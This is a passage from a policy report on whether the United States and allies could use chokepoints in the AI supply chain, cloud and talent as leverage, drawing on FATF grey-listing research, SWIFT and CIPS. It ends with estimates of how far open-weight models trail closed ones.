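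SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, shows how a hub can form without anyone planning one. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and made it admit more kinds of institution, which left banks even more dependent on it.

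SWIFT's founders put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. The United States therefore lacks sole authority over the organization. Farrell and Newman expect the United States to have both powers there only while it and its European allies agree.

Their other case is the internet, which became more centralised than many people expected in the 1990s, when they thought no government could control it. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and a few American companies dominate online business. The United States could make those companies provide a great deal of information, but it could cut off very little because it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to exclude another country. It had chosen in the 1990s to let the industry largely regulate itself.

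Farrell and Newman offer these two histories as a first test of plausibility, and two cases cannot prove a general theory. The histories are still useful for AI because they distinguish whether a hub exists from whether anyone can use it. They also suggest that this kind of power is unlikely in ordinary goods that many sellers supply and that need no shared network.

### What to count in AI

A measure of dependence in AI should link each country that uses chips, cloud services or talent to the country that supplies them. The best-known figures instead show where computing power ends up. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

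By coincidence, 72 percent is also the share of countries with an arrow to the United States in the portfolio network. An arrow means that a country depends on the United States, but the computing figure measures only how much computing power the United States has. If Americans used all of those chips themselves, no outsider would depend on them.

Finding the dependence requires tracing the supply chain back from the user. A company in Brazil might rent computing power from an American cloud provider. The provider bought its chips from Nvidia, Nvidia had a Taiwanese company make them, and that company used Dutch machines. In-degree counts only direct ties, so the Dutch company's count would include its handful of customers but not the Brazilian company, which also needs those machines.

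The main layers look like this:

| Layer | Main suppliers | States with jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | One: ASML | Netherlands; United States through American parts and technology |
| Making leading AI chips | One dominant: TSMC | Taiwan; United States through American equipment and TSMC's plant in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea for two; United States for Micron |
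| Chip design | Five large: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States for four; China for Huawei |
| Data centres | Many, with most of the capacity in the United States | The state where the building stands |
| Ownership of AI chips, including the large clouds | Five hold most: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States, alongside the state where the machines stand |

Several of these layers are more concentrated than finance ever was. But some of their suppliers became central in a different way from New York, which affects how long they are likely to stay central.

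### Machines, factories and memory

Makers of the most advanced chips rely on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon, and ASML is the only company that makes them. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export these machines. The United States also has a say, because it claims authority over some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

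ASML's position rests mostly on the quality of its machines. A chip maker buys them because nobody else's can do the job, and would have good reason to buy a better one from a rival even if every other chip maker stayed with ASML. The monopoly is safe as long as the machines are extremely hard to copy. Sales also strengthen ASML's position somewhat, since each one pays for more research and gives its engineers more experience. Farrell and Newman list this kind of learning among the reasons hubs grow. But ASML probably could not keep its customers for years after losing its advantage in quality, as New York could.

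The feedback is stronger in chip making. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars, so the company with the most orders can best afford to build the next one. Its engineers also get more practice at reducing the number of faulty chips, which attracts more orders.

However, chip factories have limited capacity, so an extra customer at a full factory makes the others wait, whereas an extra trader makes a financial market more liquid for everyone else. American policy already treats this capacity as something to ration. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* mentions a licensing rule for Nvidia's H200 chip that bars exports to China from reducing the capacity available to American customers. Long waits also give customers a reason to help a second supplier, such as Samsung or Intel, become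 good enough to use.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. The industry has common standards for it, so buyers can and do use more than one supplier and face little lock-in. They still depend on the suppliers as a group, because there are only three large ones. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Two of the three suppliers are South Korean, so the United States could not cut off access to this memory by itself.

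### Chip design

Nvidia designs chips that other companies manufacture. According to Stanford HAI, its chips account for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks five designers, which together account for the large majority of that power. Four of the five are American, so nearly every country with a serious AI data centre probably depends on the United States for chip design.

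Even China does. Analysts often count computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Smuggled chips alone would put China far above the 7.5 percent cut-off, before one counts any that it bought legally. The low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, would be enough too. (An arrow drawn from smuggled goods is also a reminder that depending on a hub and obeying it are different things.)

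Among the hardware layers, chip design has the closest counterpart to liquidity. Programmers have been writing software for Nvidia's chips for nearly two decades, so a new developer can find working code, and people who know how to use it, more easily than for a less common chip. Whatever the developer writes then adds to the code available for Nvidia's chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists more mature software, better performance and larger supply among the reasons smugglers want American chips. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the demand comes from lock-in and how much from the chips being better.

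Lock-in is fairly weak for the largest customers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from the American company Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts the world's total stock at 17.1 million. Google can afford to write the software its chips need, which most companies cannot.

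Losing customers to Google is bad for Nvidia, but it need not concern an AI club. A customer who switches still buys from an American company, so the United States has as much authority over the customer's chips as before. The club depends on the combined market share of companies within its members' legal reach, which could stay very high even if those companies competed fiercely.

### Data centres

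Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Performance is a better measure of AI capacity, because one data centre may hold a hundred thousand accelerators and another a few racks of ordinary servers. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031.

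China's 2025 figure of 15 percent and the newer figure of 10 percent come from different methods, so the difference does not show that China fell behind. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden from outsiders.

The American lead in this layer is large but could shrink faster than a financial lead. Investors rarely move much of their money from one country to another, according to Oatley and colleagues, so the pattern of holdings changes slowly. The stock of AI chips is mostly new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, each year's sales would be 0.4 times the next year's, and the latest year would account for

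$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots} = 0.6$$

or 60 percent of everything ever sold. A country that started with nothing and bought 30 percent of one year's chips would end that year with 18 percent of the world's total, more than either estimate for China.

Preferential attachment also does little to keep data centres in the United States. A data centre in Virginia benefits a little from having others nearby, because they bring good network connections and experienced builders, but it also competes with them for electricity. A country with cheap power and quick permits could attract a great deal of construction. It would still need the chips, though, so the American position in data centres is only as durable as American control over who can buy chips.

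AI also differs from finance in its second-largest centre, which is China. In finance it was Britain, which worked out the Basel capital rule with the United States. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. If China stays outside the club, the most important outsider is also the one that depends least on the club's data centres.

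### Cloud

Companies sometimes own AI chips located in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership is a better guide to what a club could withhold than shares of cloud revenue, which also include ordinary storage and web hosting. But it is still an imperfect guide, because these companies use many of the chips for their own products.

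Customers cannot be identified from ownership data either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that location does not identify the customers either, because they can use many of the machines from anywhere. Calculating an in-degree for cloud would require the share of each country's AI work that runs on American-owned machines, which these figures do not include. They show that the American providers are very large, but not how many outsiders would count as dependent on them.

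Cloud does have a counterpart to liquidity. A provider with many customers can offer machines at short notice because its customers do not all need them at once, and this attracts more customers. The advantage disappears when every machine is busy. Switching providers is also costly, because customers have to move large amounts of data and rewrite software that relies on the old provider's services. To avoid being tied to one provider, large customers often spread their work over several, but this does not reduce their dependence on the United States if all of those providers are American.

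Cloud is the AI layer most like SWIFT. Nvidia sells a chip once, and the chip keeps working even if the American government later objects to the buyer. A cloud provider supplies its service continuously, keeps records of its customers' accounts and can close those accounts. In principle, a state could therefore use the provider both to monitor customers and to cut them off, the two powers Farrell and Newman describe.

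In practice, the United States has done little to monitor foreign cloud users or cut them off. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power without a know-your-customer rule or something similar. Epoch AI notes in its study of smuggling that American export controls generally permit Chinese companies to use cloud computing outside China. The United States was in a similar position with the internet, where the hubs were within its reach but it lacked some of the legal means to use them.

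A legislature can create the missing legal machinery faster than a country can build a hub, so this weakness may not last. But the legislature would have to regulate private companies, whose share of AI computing capacity Epoch AI estimates rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. American companies would lose foreign customers under a strict rule and would probably fight it.

A rule that covers American companies also misses foreign companies that use American chips. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Malaysia, both the Malaysian and the American governments can give it orders. If a Malaysian company owns the data centre and fills it with Nvidia chips, the United States has to rely on whatever conditions it attached to the chips' sale.

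### Researchers

Figures on talent are weaker than those on chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, cites a count by *The Economist* in which China and the United States have the most top AI researchers. The count draws on NeurIPS, a large academic conference, and assigns researchers to the country where they work rather than the one they come from. But publishing a good conference paper doesn't show that someone knows how to train a frontier model, and many of the people who do know work for companies that publish little about it.

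Skilled researchers attract other researchers, much as liquidity in a market attracts more liquidity. A researcher wants able colleagues, a choice of employers and enough chips to test ideas, and these are easier to find where many researchers already work. Her arrival then makes the place more attractive to the next person. If the count is roughly right, this process has produced two large clusters, one of them in China.

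But a cluster of people gives a government much less power than a cluster of banks or chips. The government cannot see what those people know or shut off access to their knowledge. It can usually only control who enters the country and restrict what its own people do abroad. The United States did the latter in October 2022, when it barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting certain advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Such a rule can deprive a factory of experienced staff, but their colleagues keep what they have already learned from them.

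For talent, $L$ could even be negative, because cutting off access may help the outsider. An expelled foreign researcher takes her knowledge with her, whereas the money in a foreign bank's frozen account stays in the country that froze it. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California before American officials came to suspect him of communist sympathies. They kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the country's missile development.

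A club therefore has more to gain by letting researchers in than by threatening to keep them out. Generous visas would strengthen its own laboratories, and the chance to send students and scientists might give some countries a reason to cooperate. That reason would be modest, because a talented researcher can often get a visa whether or not her government follows the club's rules.

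## What an outsider loses when access is cut, and what it can build instead

A club that controls a hub can threaten to cut off an outsider's access. The strength of the threat depends on $L$, the outsider's loss after it has switched to whatever substitutes it can find. Finance is the best place to measure this loss because FATF has publicly listed dozens of countries since 2010. Researchers can check what happened to those countries' foreign money, though they disagree about whether it changed much.

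### Getting on the list and off it

FATF lists a country after a long inspection, which *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes. FATF's secretariat sets a timetable with the country at least six months before the visit. About five experts from other countries, including specialists in law, finance and policing, study the country's laws and records. They spend about ten working days there and draft a report. At least 27 weeks after the visit, FATF's full membership discusses the report at a meeting called a *plenary*. The country can dispute its ratings during the process, but the plenary decides the final wording.

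A poor result can put the country on one of two lists, which FATF updates every February, June and October. The grey list covers countries that have serious gaps in their controls and have committed to an action plan to close them by agreed dates. The black list covers countries that FATF calls on others to act against. To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan, and inspectors must then visit and confirm that the reforms are working and likely to last.

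Côte d'Ivoire took two years to do this. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), it joined the list on 25 October 2024 and agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete, which cleared the way for the visit. On 30 October the plenary removed Côte d'Ivoire together with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco. It added no countries, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Since FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June, 18 remain:

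| List | What FATF asks of others | Who is on it after 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Restrict or stop financial dealings | Iran, North Korea |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Stricter checks, in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Grey list | No blanket requirement for stricter checks | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

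FATF can also raise the pressure in stages. It has told Myanmar that it will consider countermeasures if it sees no further progress by February 2027, and has given Vietnam the same deadline before it considers unspecified "next steps".

Grey-listing imposes no formal penalty on a country. FATF does not ask banks to run stricter checks on every customer connected to the country, and American banks' legal duties come from American law, not from FATF. Any loss comes from foreign banks choosing to do less business there.

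### Do banks punish listed countries?

The political scientist Julia Morse thinks market reactions to FATF's list explain its influence. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk. Some of them move money out of listed countries, which makes it more expensive for a government to keep refusing to comply. Her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds that when foreign banks restrict their lending, the listed country's own banks press for new laws, and politicians who would ignore FATF may listen to them.

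Morse's first test concerns how soon countries made it a crime to finance terrorism. One version, in the appendix to her article, covers 137 countries, 74 of which passed such a law during the period. Among countries that still lacked one, listed countries passed it at roughly nine times the rate of unlisted countries, after adjusting for differences such as amount of credit and alliance with the United States. In other versions, the ratio is between about six and ten.

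The effect is very large, but its size does not show that banks caused it. FATF lists countries partly because they lack such laws, and it wants the laws passed before it takes a country off the list. Morse therefore also checked whether listing has more effect on countries that are more integrated into world financial markets. It does, as one would expect if governments worry about losing foreign money.

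Her second test measures the money directly, using quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 on *cross-border bank liabilities*, chiefly deposits and debt that banks owe across borders. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 percent in these liabilities. As a check, she treated the listings of 2010 to 2012 as if they had happened in 2006 to 2008, and found no fall. This suggests that the listed countries were not already losing foreign money before they were listed.

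In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran the second test and found that its sample left out most of the listed countries. Morse's model adjusts for inflation, growth, debt and several other conditions, and it drops any quarter missing one of those figures. This leaves 656 of 3,288 observations and only 10 of the 47 listed countries.

Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the adjustments but kept the small sample, and the fall remained. When they restored the missing countries, it shrank to less than 3 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. So the original result depended on which countries were in the sample. The ten with complete statistics may really have lost money, but their losses are little evidence of what happened to the other 37.

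In her appendix, Morse replaced the exchange rate with the trade balance as one of the adjustments, and the estimated fall rose to between 23 and 25 percent. An estimate that changes this much with the choice of adjustments and countries is not a reliable measure of $L$.

Case-Ruchala and Nance later looked for losses in foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and World Bank aid. They also used a newer method that compares countries listed at different times with countries that FATF never listed. None of the average effects was statistically significant. But for bank liabilities, the newer method's 95 percent interval ran from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent, so it cannot rule out Morse's 14 percent loss or a much larger one.

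Interviews with people who help banks vet customers suggest why the effect of listing a country might be small. Banks screen customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists, many of which disagree. They also buy detailed files on individual customers from specialist companies. A bank that already knows who owns a Kenyan exporter and who buys from it learns little from seeing Kenya on a list.

### A smaller loss than either side first suggested

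The newest estimates, from Lagarda and Verastegui at the Inter-American Development Bank, do show a loss. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. They had to separate the effect of listing from that of weak institutions, which make a country more likely to be listed but might put investors off anyway. They also had to account for the many other things that affect flows of foreign money, such as American interest rates.

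In one of their methods, Lagarda and Verastegui use machine learning to choose which of many economic conditions to adjust for. With this method, they find that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing. Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund introduced this kind of selection to the subject in 2021, and found that foreign direct investment fell after grey-listing, though by very different amounts in different countries.

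Their other method is to look for a sudden change when FATF publishes the list. A country's institutions do not become much worse overnight, so a sharp drop at that moment probably comes from the listing. They find a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. But quarterly data offer few observations close to the date, and any other bad news in the same quarter can look like an effect of the list.

The loss falls mainly on emerging and developing economies, and on economies more open to trade. Money coming in drops more consistently than money going out. Earlier work on SWIFT messages, which Lagarda and Verastegui cite, similarly found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. After a country leaves the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow returns. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this to the cost of rebuilding relationships with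 correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments on their behalf.

These results conflict less with those of Case-Ruchala and Nance than they seem to. Suppose a country's banks owe foreigners the equivalent of 40 percent of its yearly output, or 160 percent of its quarterly output. If inflows fall by 2 percent of quarterly output, the total debt is only about 1.25 percent lower after one quarter than it would have been. A test that cannot distinguish a 35 percent fall from a 26 percent rise is unlikely to detect so small a change. Grey-listing most plausibly has a modest effect, concentrated in countries that depend heavily on foreign banks.

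A country that produces 100 billion dollars a year, or 25 billion a quarter, would receive 325 to 650 million dollars less for each quarter the fall lasts. Its citizens would not become poorer by that amount, because much of the missing money would have been loans and investments on which foreigners expected a return. Some of it may also have arrived through channels that the figures don't cover.

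Average effects can hide serious harm to particular people. Just Security reports that grey-listing often leads commercial banks and donors such as the World Bank to treat a whole country as high-risk and to slow or suddenly halt payments. A charity that depends on a grant cannot wait two years for its government to finish an action plan.

The reforms themselves also have economic effects. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, find that stronger controls after FATF evaluations reduce trade between countries by 4 percent on average but raise foreign direct investment by 8 percent. The loss of trade is much smaller where trading partners adopt similar policies. In the compliance condition, the lost trade is part of the cost $c$ and the added investment is part of the market reward $r$. So even without punishment, some governments may have more to gain from anti-money-laundering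 rules than Simmons's account suggests.

### When fear does the work

A government decides before it knows how much it would lose by being listed, so the $L$ that matters is the loss it *expects*. If bankers and finance ministers believe that the grey list drives investors away, they may pass the laws even if investors would barely have reacted. Case-Ruchala and Nance, who doubt the penalty, acknowledge that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary. In later work, they describe the belief in the penalty as a myth that nevertheless changes what governments do.

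Fear of being listed could even lead researchers to underestimate the penalty. The countries with most to lose have the strongest reason to reform before FATF lists them. If many do, the list is made up partly of countries that cared less about foreign money, and the average loss among listed countries understates what the others would have suffered.

A club gives up little by making a threat of this kind, because it rarely has to carry it out. But the threat works only on governments that can comply. FATF's president said that 84 percent of assessed outcomes in the world's least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A frightened government may pass a law but still lack the trained investigators to enforce it.

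An AI club could benefit from exaggerated fears too, at least among countries that have never lost access to chips. But the Chinese government can judge the penalty from experience, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022.

### What a supplier can take back

The loss also depends on how much access the supplier can still withdraw after a sale. A bank needs the dollar system for every dollar payment, so it can no longer make those payments if its correspondent banks close its accounts. A chip keeps working even if the supplier stops selling more. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It released the model more than a year after the United States barred further sales of that chip to China in October 2023.

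Rented computing power is more like banking, and so is paid access to a closed model. The customer loses the service as soon as the provider ends it, although it may be able to move to another provider. (At the other extreme, nobody can take back a model that an outsider has already downloaded.)

Cutting off chip sales hurts more gradually, as everyone else buys newer chips. Epoch AI's finding that sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year gives a rough idea of the speed. If the world's stock of computing power grows at the same rate, a country that can buy no more chips will after one year have 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of the share it would otherwise have had. If its own industry can supply a fraction $d$ of the chips it would have bought, then after $t$ years it keeps

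$$0.4^t + d \, (1 - 0.4^t)$$

of that share. The first term is the old chips and the second is the domestic replacements. The table compares this with a customer that rents everything:

| Years after the cut | Chip buyer with no substitute | Chip buyer that can replace a quarter of its purchases | Cloud customer with no other provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 0% |
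| 2 | 16% | 37% | 0% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% | 0% |

The calculation leaves out chip failures and assumes a constant growth rate. It also measures only the country's position relative to others. In absolute terms, the chip buyer's machines can do as much work after three years as on the day of the cut, and better software may let them do more.

A club might deny an outsider new chips to penalize it for refusing the club's rule, or to stop it from training a dangerous model. Denial can be a fairly strong penalty because the outsider falls behind its competitors, especially after the first year. But the outsider's old chips may be enough to train a dangerous model, in which case denial doesn't prevent the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

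Outsiders can also see that rented access is easier to lose than chips they own. A government that expects trouble with the club has a good reason to buy chips and put them in its own data centres, even if renting would be cheaper. So a cautious outsider will avoid depending on the AI services that a club can cut off fastest.

### What chip controls have cost China

Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without American controls, so any estimate of the loss has to rely on indirect evidence. China's small share of the world's AI computing power is consistent with a large loss. But some of the gap with the United States would surely exist anyway, since American companies have invested enormous sums.

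Smuggling is better evidence that the controls have hurt China, since buyers would not take the legal risk if they could get equally good chips at home. It also got many chips past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025 if the United States had stopped all the smuggling and nothing else had changed.

Renting chips reduces the loss further, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy them may still be able to rent them legally in another country. To impose the full loss, a club would have to restrict both sales and rentals, and it would lose both groups of customers.

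Domestic chips are a weaker substitute so far. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's share of new production is similar to its share of existing computing power, somewhat more than 60 percent, then Huawei's output is at most about 2.5 percent of the world's new computing power. China would need about 10 percent to keep its current share, so Huawei alone could cover only about a quarter of the need, as in the third column of the table. Other Chinese chip designers would cover some of the rest.

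Even that quarter partly depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, so a substitute for one hub can depend on another. Epoch AI thinks that without this memory, Huawei could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's output by 2028, which by the same arithmetic would cover about 6 percent of the need. Huawei's total output could still rise, because Nvidia's is rising too.

China's experience suggests that losing access to chips is expensive but bearable for a large country with its own engineers and factories. It is weak evidence about a country like Brazil, which has no equivalent of Huawei. Such a country would lose more if the club cut off both chips and cloud services, unless China had enough spare chips to sell it some.

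### Other ways to pay

Payment systems are easier to build than advanced chips, but attracting users to them is harder. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze Russian central bank assets and banned banks from SWIFT. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) counts these measures as part of a new phase of economic warfare. A bank facing such a ban needs another way to send payment instructions, another bank willing to handle the money, and a currency that the recipient will accept.

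China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, can partly replace the access an outsider loses. The People's Bank of China launched it in 2015 to settle international payments in renminbi, the Chinese currency. A Russian importer can use it to pay a Chinese supplier without sending dollars through New York. A Brazilian supplier may be less willing to accept renminbi, because they are harder than dollars to exchange and invest outside China. Many banks also still use SWIFT messages to reach CIPS, so a ban from SWIFT can make CIPS harder to use.

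CIPS is therefore a good substitute for countries that trade heavily with China, but a much poorer one for countries that mainly need dollars. It becomes more useful with every bank that joins, just as New York did. A new Chinese AI chip depends less on how many others use it. If it performed as well as Nvidia's and had good software, Chinese developers would have good reason to buy it immediately.

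Stablecoins, a type of digital token, are another substitute. The most common kind is meant to be worth one dollar because the issuer promises to exchange it for a dollar. Two people can transfer them without a correspondent bank. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that people in grey-listed countries may switch to stablecoins or informal money transfers, neither of which appears in their data. If so, their estimates overstate the loss from listing.

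But a dollar stablecoin still depends on the dollar, even though it replaces the bank. The issuer needs safe dollar assets to back its tokens, and issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze particular tokens. A government with authority over the issuer therefore gains a new way to apply pressure. FATF is also trying to close this route. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that FATF agreed at its October 2026 meeting to speed up enforcement of its rules on virtual assets, which include stablecoins.

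### Why using the threat weakens it

An outsider will build a substitute if the expected saving exceeds the cost. Let $\pi$ be the chance it sees of losing access, $L_0$ its loss without the substitute, $L_1$ its loss with it, and $K$ the cost of building it. The project is worthwhile when

$$\pi \, (L_0 - L_1) > K$$

With the invented figures from the start of this report, a substitute reduces the loss from a cut from 20 to 8, a saving of 12. If the substitute costs 3, it is worth building once the outsider thinks the chance of a cut is above 25 percent. A government that had put the chance at 10 percent may well raise its estimate above 25 percent after watching the club cut off somebody else. If it then builds the substitute, the club's next threat puts only 8 at risk.

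Chip controls also reduce $K$ for the target. Chinese developers who cannot buy enough chips from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue and customer feedback to improve its next chip. Programmers who adapt their software to Huawei's chips save later customers some work. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to win those customers from Nvidia, a better competitor.

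Frontier chips take longer to replace because they keep improving. Chinese chip makers have to keep investing just to stop the gap from widening, so a threat to withhold chips may remain effective for years even as it pushes money into domestic production. CIPS doesn't have this problem, because sending payment instructions doesn't require a system that becomes 2.5 times more powerful every year.

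An outsider's incentive to build its own system also depends on whether it can escape the club's pressure in another way. Of the 57 countries that Morse counts on FATF's lists between 2010 and mid-2016, 46 had left the lists by the end of that period. A country that can leave within a few years by changing its laws has little reason to build an expensive new payment system. If a government believes that the club will restrict its access to chips whatever laws it passes, making its own chips is the only protection left.

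## How AI models reach outsiders without passing through the hub

A country that can't buy or make enough chips may still obtain models that other countries trained on theirs. Once it has a copy of a model's weights, it can run the model for years without needing anything more from the supplier. Finance has no close equivalent, because a bank needs the dollar system for every payment, and the hub can inspect or refuse each one.

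The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used a Chinese model this way in the summer of 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They sent nothing to Z.ai, so the company could not see their queries or stop them.

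By releasing its model's weights, Z.ai had given up both powers that Farrell and Newman attribute to a hub: watching users and cutting them off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban customers or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals out.

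### Who gives the weights away

Chinese companies led in open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. The main ones are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But companies in states that would probably belong to a club, such as Nvidia and the American company Reflection, have released weights too. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that France's Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

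In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared the leading Chinese and American open-weight models on 3 December. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a test score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. For the American model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days.

Neither a club of Western states nor the Chinese government could have kept capable models from the public for long by forbidding only its own companies to release weights. Outsiders would still have had Kimi if the Western states had imposed the ban. A Chinese ban would have left them with Ergo and added at most 84 days to the delay.

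The likely club members have not restricted their own companies so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, says that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

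### How far open models trail

Estimates of the delay range from about two to eight months. Epoch AI and Raschka use general test scores, while AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure only hacking ability. CAISI has measured both general and hacking ability, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of CAISI's general results.

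| Source | Ability | Open models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
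| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release |

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the closed model as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

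This is a generous standard, since an open model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average delay rose from four months to six. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it compares an average over nearly three years with one over five months.

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The delay grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. A figure taken at release will therefore usually be lower than a daily average like Epoch AI's.

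General scores may also flatter open models. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. CAISI's results fit this. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. (The private test may simply be harder, which would spread the scores out even if nobody had tuned anything.)

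AISI used two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such networks, and they lack the defenders and alarms that a real company might have. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

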